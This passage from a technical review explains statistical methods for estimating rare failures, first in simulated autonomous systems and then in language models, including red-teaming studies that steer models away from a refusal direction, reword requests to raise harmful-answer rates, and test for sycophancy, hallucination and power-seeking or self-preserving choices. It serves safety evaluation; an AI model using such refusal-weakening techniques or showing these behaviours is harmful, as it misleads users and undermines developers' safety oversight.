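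In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train neural networks to produce such a proposal. Given the current state, the networks output the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. As in the cross-entropy method, training aims to make the disturbances in failing runs as probable as possible, which requires failing runs in the right proportions.

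Their algorithm, SPAIS, obtains these by keeping a set of runs and updating it in rounds:

1. For each run in the set, the simulator produces a new run from the current proposal.
2. The algorithm gives both runs a score. This is the importance weight multiplied by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a run approaches and passes the failure threshold.
3. The new run replaces the old one if its score is higher. Otherwise it does so with probability equal to the new score divided by the old.
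4. The algorithm adjusts the networks to make the disturbances in the updated set more probable.

The replacement rule is Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling technique. SPAIS trains with the smooth score because, under a strict failure test, nearly every run would score zero and the set could not move gradually towards failure. The final estimate instead applies the real failure test to every run from every round, and weights each run based on the proposal that produced it. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the bandit average.

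Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four simulated systems:

- a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it;
- a car approaching a pedestrian whose movements vary and whom the car perceives imperfectly;
- an aircraft avoiding another whose vertical speed varies;
- an F-16 fighter that pulls out of a dive automatically despite errors in its orientation sensors.

The table gives the average size of the relative error over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method used the same distribution of disturbances in every state. "Policy gradient" is an earlier method by Corso and colleagues.

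| System | μ | Steps | Naive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Two aircraft | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction, and its estimate was 54% too low on average. SPAIS learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 million runs to match SPAIS's accuracy on the F-16, 24 times as many as SPAIS used.

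Ten repetitions are too few for close comparisons. Naive Monte Carlo should have an average error of 46% for the pedestrian and 44% for the F-16, but the measured errors were 28% and 74%. SPAIS's advantage is too large to be due to chance on most of the systems, but it is doubtful for the two aircraft. The reference values of μ are also uncertain. They come from 10 million naive runs, which produced only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's reference value has an error of about 7%. SPAIS's 6% error there is about the smallest the test could have detected.

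### Several proposals at once

In 2022, Corso and colleagues trained state-dependent proposals with two reinforcement learning techniques. Their policy gradient method makes the disturbances in heavily weighted failing runs more probable, and gradually raises the failure threshold, as the cross-entropy method does. Their value-based method learns to predict the probability of failure after each disturbance and uses that prediction in the formula for the ideal proposal.

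A single bell-shaped proposal tends to converge on one failure mode, so they also trained two or four proposals at once. As SAIS later did, they updated each proposal using only the runs it was most likely to have produced, and calculated the weights with the balance heuristic.

On the pendulum, with 50,000 runs and forces of any size, the policy gradient method had an average error of 51% with one proposal, 10% with two and 14% with four. The two proposals each specialised in one direction. The value-based method's error was at least 30%, apparently because both proposals learned from the same stored runs and tried to cover both directions. In the later comparison, Delecki and colleagues report a 47% error for the policy gradient method on the pendulum, close to what Corso and colleagues found with one proposal. Using two proposals would have brought the method much nearer to SPAIS.

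Adding a defensive component mostly did not help. With two policy gradient proposals, it raised the error from 10% to 21%, although with ten repetitions a difference of that size could be due to chance. Corso and colleagues suggest that runs from the target distribution almost never fail and so contribute nothing, and that the learned proposals were close enough to the target distribution that the protection was unnecessary.

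In early trials, both methods failed when each step had many separate disturbances. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) instead treat all the disturbances in a run as one long list and fit a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions to it. For an F-16 whose roll and pitch sensors drift, the list has 202 numbers. An ordinary component needs more than 20,000 numbers to describe how 202 disturbances vary together, but each round of the cross-entropy method supplied only about 2,000 runs for fitting all eight components. Kruse and colleagues therefore let each component vary freely in only eight directions, which takes about 1,600 numbers per component.

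The F-16 could fail either by stalling or by hitting the ground. The ordinary mixtures produced only stalls, while the restricted ones produced both. Yet the ordinary mixtures scored higher on average on an automatic measure of coverage, which compared disturbances instead of flights. Kruse and colleagues noticed that the ground collisions were missing only when they plotted the flights.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

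Engineers often use a simplified model to calculate a set of starting conditions from which a system should be safe. Dietrich and colleagues estimate how often runs from such a set fail in a more realistic simulator, and put an upper bound on that probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results of a few simulations. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every possible start.
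2. Choose further starts to simulate. Most are close to the predicted boundary between safety and failure, or in places where the prediction is very uncertain, and a fixed share are random.
3. Draw a simple shape around the predicted failures and use a uniform distribution over it as the fitted proposal.
4. Mix this with the original distribution, run the final simulations and calculate the bound described in the section on two-stage estimates.

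In the car-braking test, the car could decelerate at 8 m/s² in the simplified model but only 3 m/s² in the realistic simulation, where 0.845% of starts led to a collision. The gap between the bound and this collision rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of final runs. With naive Monte Carlo, it shrank roughly as 1/√N. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because the part of the bound that reflects the variance shrinks only as 1/√N.

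Their other test used a drone that had to stay below 1.5 metres and, after the first second, above 0.92 metres. The Gaussian process missed some of the failures, so only 15% of the runs came from the fitted proposal. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from naive Monte Carlo and a true failure probability of about 0.0137. These failures were not rare, since a million naive runs would have produced about 13,700 of them, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method works at 10⁻⁵ or below.

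The defensive component keeps the bound valid even when the fitted proposal misses failures. The bound requires the tester to know the probability of every start under both distributions, and to fix the proposal and the number of runs before the final stage. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published by DNV, the certification company where one of the researchers works, adds that the simulator must reflect the real system well enough and that the original distribution must be appropriate. The 0.845% figure from the braking test is not a collision rate for any road, because the test drew speeds and distances uniformly from the supposedly safe set and real driving doesn't follow that distribution.

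### What the simulators provide

Simulators make importance weights easy to calculate because the experimenters choose the probabilities of the disturbances. They also make it easy to restart from any state, and Uesato and colleagues could place the humanoid in any of 60 million poses. A measurement, such as the height of a robot's head or the distance between two cars, defines failure and often also shows how close a safe run came to failing.

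Language-model agents often lack these advantages. A tester can calculate the probability of each word the model produces, but seldom knows how likely each user request, web page or software error is in deployment. An agent that has sent an email or changed an outside service can't easily return to its earlier state, and a judge may struggle to decide whether the agent misled a user. Yang and colleagues note that proposals in finance and manufacturing often rely on mathematical analysis or the known structure of the problem. Language-model testers rarely know in advance which sequences of words lead to a failure.

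## Language models: rare inputs that trigger a given output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a much simpler problem that keeps most of the advantages of a simulator. The tester specifies the distribution of inputs, so they know how likely each one is. The model always outputs the token it ranks highest, so the input alone determines the output. A failure occurs when the model outputs one chosen token, which a program can check. The failure probability μ is the probability that a random input from this distribution produces that token.

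The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, acknowledges that developers seldom worry about single tokens, which they could block with a filter. The single-token problem is a starting point. Later researchers have scored the same methods differently, made forecasts for much larger numbers of queries, or replaced the single token with whole harmful answers, where the randomness is in the model's response to a fixed input.

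Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and random English or Spanish words. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently, so the inputs resemble real text only loosely. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to obtain reference probabilities, then chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which naive Monte Carlo would produce even the most common of these tokens only 0.66 times on average.

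### Two ways of choosing the inputs

Both importance sampling methods rely on logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it picks the highest. The gradient of a logit estimates how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position in the input. A single calculation gives this estimate for every position and every possible replacement.

Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) draws each position separately, as the target distribution does, but favours tokens that raise the chosen token's logit. If s is a token's average estimated effect at its position, its probability under the proposal is proportional to

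p(token) × exp(s/T),

where the constant T controls how strongly the proposal departs from the target distribution. With T = 1, a token whose s is 2 higher than another's becomes about seven times as likely relative to it. The effects depend on the rest of the input, and hence on the proposal, so ITGIS refines both together over 256 batches of 256 inputs. For each batch, it:

1. draws the inputs from the current proposal and records the importance weight of each one that produces the chosen token;
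2. calculates the gradients for these inputs and averages them with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more influence;
3. uses the new averages to set the next proposal.

The estimate is the average over all batches. Like the bandit average, it is unbiased because each proposal depends only on earlier results.

ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens. Suppose all input tokens are equally common and the chosen output token appears only when the last two input tokens are identical. No token at either position makes that output more likely than any other token does, so ITGIS cannot learn which tokens to favour. A proposal that favoured one token at both positions would find matches easily, but only matches of that token.

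Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole. Its proposal distribution is proportional to p(x) × exp(logit/T), where the logit is the chosen token's after input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a random position and proposes a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient suggests will raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the change with the same kind of rule SPAIS uses to update its set of runs. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under the proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

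The weights in MHIS contain an unknown constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same recorded inputs. MHIS is therefore a form of self-normalised importance sampling, so its estimate is only approximately unbiased. Successive inputs in a walk differ by at most one token, so they provide less information than independent draws.

### Estimating without finding a trigger

If neither method finds an input that produces the chosen token, the estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation can still give a positive estimate. It uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In these models, the last set of activations consists of 512 numbers, from which the model calculates all its logits.

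The more successful version is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

1. It runs the model on n inputs from the target distribution and stores the final activations.
2. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions.
3. It finds the smallest departure from the average activation that would put the chosen token on top.
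4. It splits each stored activation into two parts, one along the direction of that departure and one containing everything else.
5. It combines every first part with every second part, and takes the fraction of combinations that put the chosen token on top.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should rank first in about four of them. Sorting the first parts avoids checking every combination separately.

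This gain depends on both parts contributing about equally. With an even split, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10⁴ inputs to detect. If only one part matters, recombining them adds nothing, and the same token takes about 10⁸. QLD also treats the two parts as independent, although step 2 only guarantees they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its accuracy improved at first and then levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was the limiting factor.

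A simpler version, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), measures how far the chosen token's logit is below the highest logit. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to estimate how often the chosen token's logit would be the highest.

Some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Searching for an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC is also interested in activation extrapolation because developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, lowering the estimate amounts to training on the failures the search has found, which developers already do.

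### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate μ̂ by its Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error in a given direction has the same loss at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The loss is greater for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve, ax^c + b, fitted to minimise the loss on the other tokens.

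The table shows average losses over the eight kinds of input. "Constant" gives the same best guess for every token, which is effectively what naive Monte Carlo would do after the adjustment.

| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation on average, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Results varied widely with the kind of input. In the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one artificial prompt format, against 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish words. Even the best methods were imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to overestimating every probability elevenfold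 or underestimating every one about fourfold.

More advanced sampling methods might have done better. ARC mentions twisted sequential Monte Carlo as an example, but did not implement it because ARC was mainly interested in activation extrapolation.

### A different scoring rule changes the order

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the fitted curve depends on the true probabilities, which a tester would be trying to find in practice. The adjustment particularly helps methods that often return zero, because it replaces each zero with a plausible small number learned from other tokens.

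They score the unadjusted estimates instead, with a loss that stays finite at zero:

μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from μ to μ̂.

The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the function is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high has nearly the same loss as one ten times too low, about 3.0.

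Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones: the chance of passing a first threshold, then the chance of passing a second given the first, and so on. Here the thresholds apply to the margin between the chosen token's logit and the highest other logit. The method:

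1. starts with 2,000 activations from random inputs;
2. sets a threshold that 40% of them pass, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again;
3. moves each activation through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, where the chosen token comes out on top, and multiplies the surviving fractions together.

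A probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds, since 0.4²⁰ is about 10⁻⁸. The rising threshold resembles the cross-entropy method's, but the estimate comes from the surviving fractions, not importance weights. To keep the activations realistic, the random steps follow a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
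| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

The importance sampling methods, which led Wu and Hilton's ranking, now come last because they often returned zero. But the size of their losses depends heavily on ε, and the tester can at least tell from a zero that the search found nothing. QLD usually overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens, and the tester cannot see this from its output. Overestimating helps it when α = 2, because that setting penalises underestimates severely. QLD also benefited from a correction to its public code. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the corrected routine but did not expect them to matter.

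GA-AMLS is better when both kinds of error are weighted equally, although its estimates are still poor. A loss of 17 corresponds to being off by a factor of about 110 on every token, though a few extreme errors can greatly raise the average. GA-AMLS also used far more computation. In the two-layer model, each estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The importance sampling methods might have returned fewer zeros given as much time.

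Some of the measured error comes from the reference probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the tokens by how often they appeared. GA-AMLS had losses of 12 to 21 on tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, compared with 45 to 73 for QLD, but QLD did better in the two larger models on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times. Without the tokens that appeared fewer than 50 times, QLD also had the lower overall loss in the two-layer model.

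The estimates from GA-AMLS depend strongly on the distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. One estimate was at least a thousand times too low with their usual heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 11 with a normal distribution. Repeating the estimate wouldn't expose such errors, because the runs would agree closely even when they were wrong. Across five runs per token, chance differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error.

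Both activation methods may also count activations that no real input can produce. All these results come from models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu mention a later method that needs no samples and can beat Monte Carlo on rare events, but it applies to networks with random, untrained weights.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the tester can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear. The tester can then rank queries by risk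 even if they never cause a visible failure.

The failure probability μ is the average elicitation probability over all queries. If deployment draws n queries independently and runs each once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1−μ)ⁿ. The average over a small test set is an unbiased estimate of μ, but it will usually be too low if a few very risky queries account for most of the total. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Their method has three steps:

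1. Convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it.
3. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴·⁵. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. If the line is straight, it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 3.4 at 10,000 and 2.5 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 3 × 10⁻³, roughly 90 times that of the riskiest in 1,000.

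The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It holds when the distribution of the maximum score approaches a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible forms. Jones and colleagues expect this form partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so this assumption needs testing. The test set must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to lie in the tail, and its queries must come from the same distribution as deployment queries.

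In their main tests, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the forecasts' average logarithmic errors into factors.

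| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Fraction of queries above a set risk level | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Overestimates are the safer error, but they can mislead a tester who uses the forecasts to decide where to focus.

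Most of these tests concerned one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted any that contained a key term. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one-half. But 500 answers can reveal only fairly common failures, so this test provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities.

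They also tested instructions that weren't meant to cause harm. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer to a model), then tested whether these prompts led the same model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test set had done so, the forecast of how many would in a larger set was typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the normal fit. Choosing an answer from a list may not predict what a model would do in an open-ended task.

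Another experiment resembled a pilot followed by a single bandit choice. A red-teamer used forecasts from small samples to choose between having a cheap model write many queries and having an expensive one write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

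Extrapolation cannot account for a failure mode that leaves no trace in the test set. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual trick that works half the time, and the other queries carry almost no risk. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the trick, and the fitted line would then describe only the other queries, even though 100,000 queries would include the trick about twice. An importance sampling proposal could miss it too, but with a defensive component, enough further runs would eventually correct the estimate. Extrapolation improves only as the test set grows large enough to include such queries, and by then there is less need to extrapolate. Importance sampling also produces examples of the failure, which help developers study and fix it.

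Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users or attackers change their queries after deployment, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They also note that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute to estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. To reduce the compute, they suggest abandoning queries that soon look unlikely to be among the riskiest, and using importance sampling to estimate the probability for a given query.

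## Language models: harmful outputs estimated through a steered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given query. It samples answers from an altered, less safe version of the model, which serves as the proposal distribution. Each run is one complete answer to a fixed query, so each query has its own failure probability μ. A judge reads the whole answer, so a failure no longer has to be a single token or an exact sentence.

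### Repeating the same request

Angell and colleagues began with naive Monte Carlo. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

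| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it will usually miss a harmful answer that the model would give one time in ten under random sampling. The 10,000 answers were sampled randomly using the model's own token probabilities. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore reflects both the switch from greedy decoding to random sampling and the larger number of answers.

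The ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request it had answered more of them harmfully.

Even 10,000 answers leave a lot of uncertainty. A request with μ = 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in that many runs. 26% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 82% of those to Olmo-3-7B produced none, and for these the rule of three gives only an upper bound on μ, 3 × 10⁻⁴.

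The judge's mistakes also matter more as the number of answers grows. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge made mistakes less often than that on this model's answers. If errors were equally likely on every request, the error rate must have been below about one in 50,000. The error rate could be higher for models that phrase their refusals differently.

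### Building the proposal

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common by steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text but doesn't change its weights. They use the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal. Weakening the activations along this direction makes refusals less likely. The steered model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can calculate the importance weight of any answer.

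Three settings define a family of proposals:

- the steering strength, which controls how much the activations change;
- the switch point, which is the number of tokens written before the original model takes over;
- the mixing share α, which is the weight given to the original model's probabilities when the two models' probabilities are averaged at each token.

The switch point limits how much the weights vary. After it, the proposal and the original model give every token the same probability, so each remaining ratio is 1. If the proposal switches after ten tokens, only those ten affect the weight, however long the answer is. This works well if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

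Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes them less like the harmful answers that the original model would give. These are the two sources of error in the variance formula: a low failure rate under the proposal, and uneven coverage of the failures. Angell and colleagues use a pilot stage to find a compromise:

1. They draw answers to 10% of the requests, choosing the three settings at random for each answer.
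2. The judge labels each answer, and they calculate its importance weight.
3. They score every combination of settings in a grid by the cross-entropy method, which favours settings that make the heavily weighted harmful answers more probable.
4. They select the combination with the best score and use it to draw new answers to every request.

If φ stands for one combination of settings and k for the number of pilot answers, the score to minimise in step 3 is

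−(1/k) Σ w(y) f(y) ln q_φ(y).

Calculating this for another combination requires no new answers, only the probabilities which that combination gives to the existing ones.

Yang and colleagues object that the method depends on examples of the failure, which may be hard to obtain. For harmful requests, this is mainly a problem for the pilot. The steering direction comes from the requests, but if the pilot produces no harmful answers, the score in step 3 is zero for every setting.

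The pilot draws from many combinations of settings, but the final stage uses a single one for all requests, and no bandit algorithm adjusts the choice as results come in. If the tester adds up the scoring formula's results for all pilot requests, each request's expected contribution is proportional to its own μ, so a request with μ = 0.1 counts about a thousand times as much as one with μ = 10⁻⁴. The selected settings may then be best for requests that hardly need importance sampling, and steer too weakly for the rare failures.

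A tester could correct this by giving each pilot request equal influence or by keeping several steering strengths in the final proposal. The second option would make the proposal a mixture, like those in the two-stage scheme.

### Mixing by token or by answer

With any α above zero, the proposal can produce every answer the original model can. But the limit on the weights depends on whether the tester mixes the models at every token or once per answer.

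With token-by-token mixing, the proposal gives each token at least α times its original probability, so the ratio of original to proposal probability is at most 1/α for each token. The weight of an answer with T tokens is the product of these T ratios, so it is at most α⁻ᵀ.

With whole-answer mixing, the tester picks the original model with probability α and the steered model otherwise, and the chosen model writes the entire answer. This is the defensive mixture from the two-stage scheme, and it caps the importance weight at 1/α for an answer of any length.

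| Method | Cap on the weight | Value for α = 0.5 and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing at every token | α⁻ᵀ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Mixing at every token, switching after 10 tokens | α⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Choosing one model for the whole answer | 1/α | 2 |

Few answers will come near the largest cap, but small differences at each token can still produce very large weights. Suppose the steered model makes each token of a 100-token harmful answer 20% less likely than the original model does. Without mixing, the answer's weight is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁹. Token-by-token mixing with α = 0.5 makes each token only 10% less likely, which still gives a weight of about 38,000, while whole-answer mixing with the same α keeps the weight below 2.

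Whole-answer mixing requires no extra probability calculations, because the tester already needs each answer's probability under both models. It draws fewer answers from the steered model, but with α = 0.5 this at most doubles the mean squared weight of the harmful answers.

A tester could also combine the two methods by drawing most answers from the tuned token-level proposal and a fixed share from the original model. This would limit the variance, but small samples could still miss a type of harmful answer that the steered model rarely gives, as in the four-type example.

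### How well the estimates agreed

Angell and colleagues drew up to 1,000 answers per request from the selected proposal and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling matched the larger sample with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 answers from naive Monte Carlo would contain no failures 95% of the time. Importance sampling with 500 answers also found more requests with a non-zero risk than naive Monte Carlo with 1,000.

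But 10,000 ordinary answers can only roughly confirm a probability of 10⁻⁴, because they contain one harmful answer on average. The reference value could easily be zero, 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴, and its relative error is about 100%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the references are less reliable for rare failures. The 10- to 20-fold saving is therefore better supported for requests with a μ of 10⁻³ or more, where the reference contains at least ten harmful answers on average.

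The comparison also leaves out every request whose reference value was zero, which removes most of the requests to Olmo-3-7B and distorts the results for the rest. For requests with μ = 10⁻⁴, the non-zero reference values average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For requests with μ = 10⁻⁵, only about one reference value in ten is above zero, and each of those is at least ten times too high. A perfect estimator would therefore appear to underestimate the rarest failures.

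The measured advantage over naive Monte Carlo also depends partly on the minimum value allowed for estimates. Angell and colleagues measured error by the logarithm of the ratio between an estimate and its reference, and replaced all estimates below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. When the reference is 10⁻⁴, a naive estimate of zero therefore counts as a hundredfold error. With a minimum of 10⁻⁵, it would count as only a tenfold error.

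In a further test, the settings selected in the pilot had a lower mean squared error than the alternative steering strengths for every model. Mean squared error, like the selection score, mostly reflects errors on common failures. A 10% error adds 10⁻⁴ to the sum of squared errors when μ is 0.1, but even a tenfold overestimate adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁷ when μ is 10⁻⁴. The test therefore provides little evidence that the selected settings were best for rare failures.

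Some of the published estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 answers. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful answer in 200 billion. An estimate this small means that the original model would almost never have given the harmful answers in the sample. It does not rule out other harmful answers that the steered model seldom writes but the original model gives more often.

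An estimate of this kind is more useful as a lower bound. The importance sampling estimate is unbiased and can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that μ is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, assuming that the judge is right. The estimate gives no upper bound, which a developer would need to show that the model is safe.

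### Sycophancy and invented facts

Angell and colleagues also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), which can both occur with harmless questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using 20 questions for each behaviour, all worded in a way that could lead a model into it.

To find the steering direction, they compared answers that showed the behaviour with answers that didn't. They produced the first set by instructing the model to be sycophantic or to invent facts, rather than waiting for natural examples. They also used the pilot to choose which layer of the model to steer. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The coherence score matters because strong steering can produce nonsense.

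Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination in both models.

These results don't show how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because a typical harmless question would almost never produce sycophancy, and 10,000 ordinary answers would then have been too few to check the estimates.

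### Rewording the request

The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how the user words the request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the model, and estimated μ for every version. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The table shows one request, with the highest estimate among its 25 rewordings for each model.

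| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

If users of Llama-3.1-8B were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1%. An estimate based on the original wording alone would be more than 80,000 times too low.

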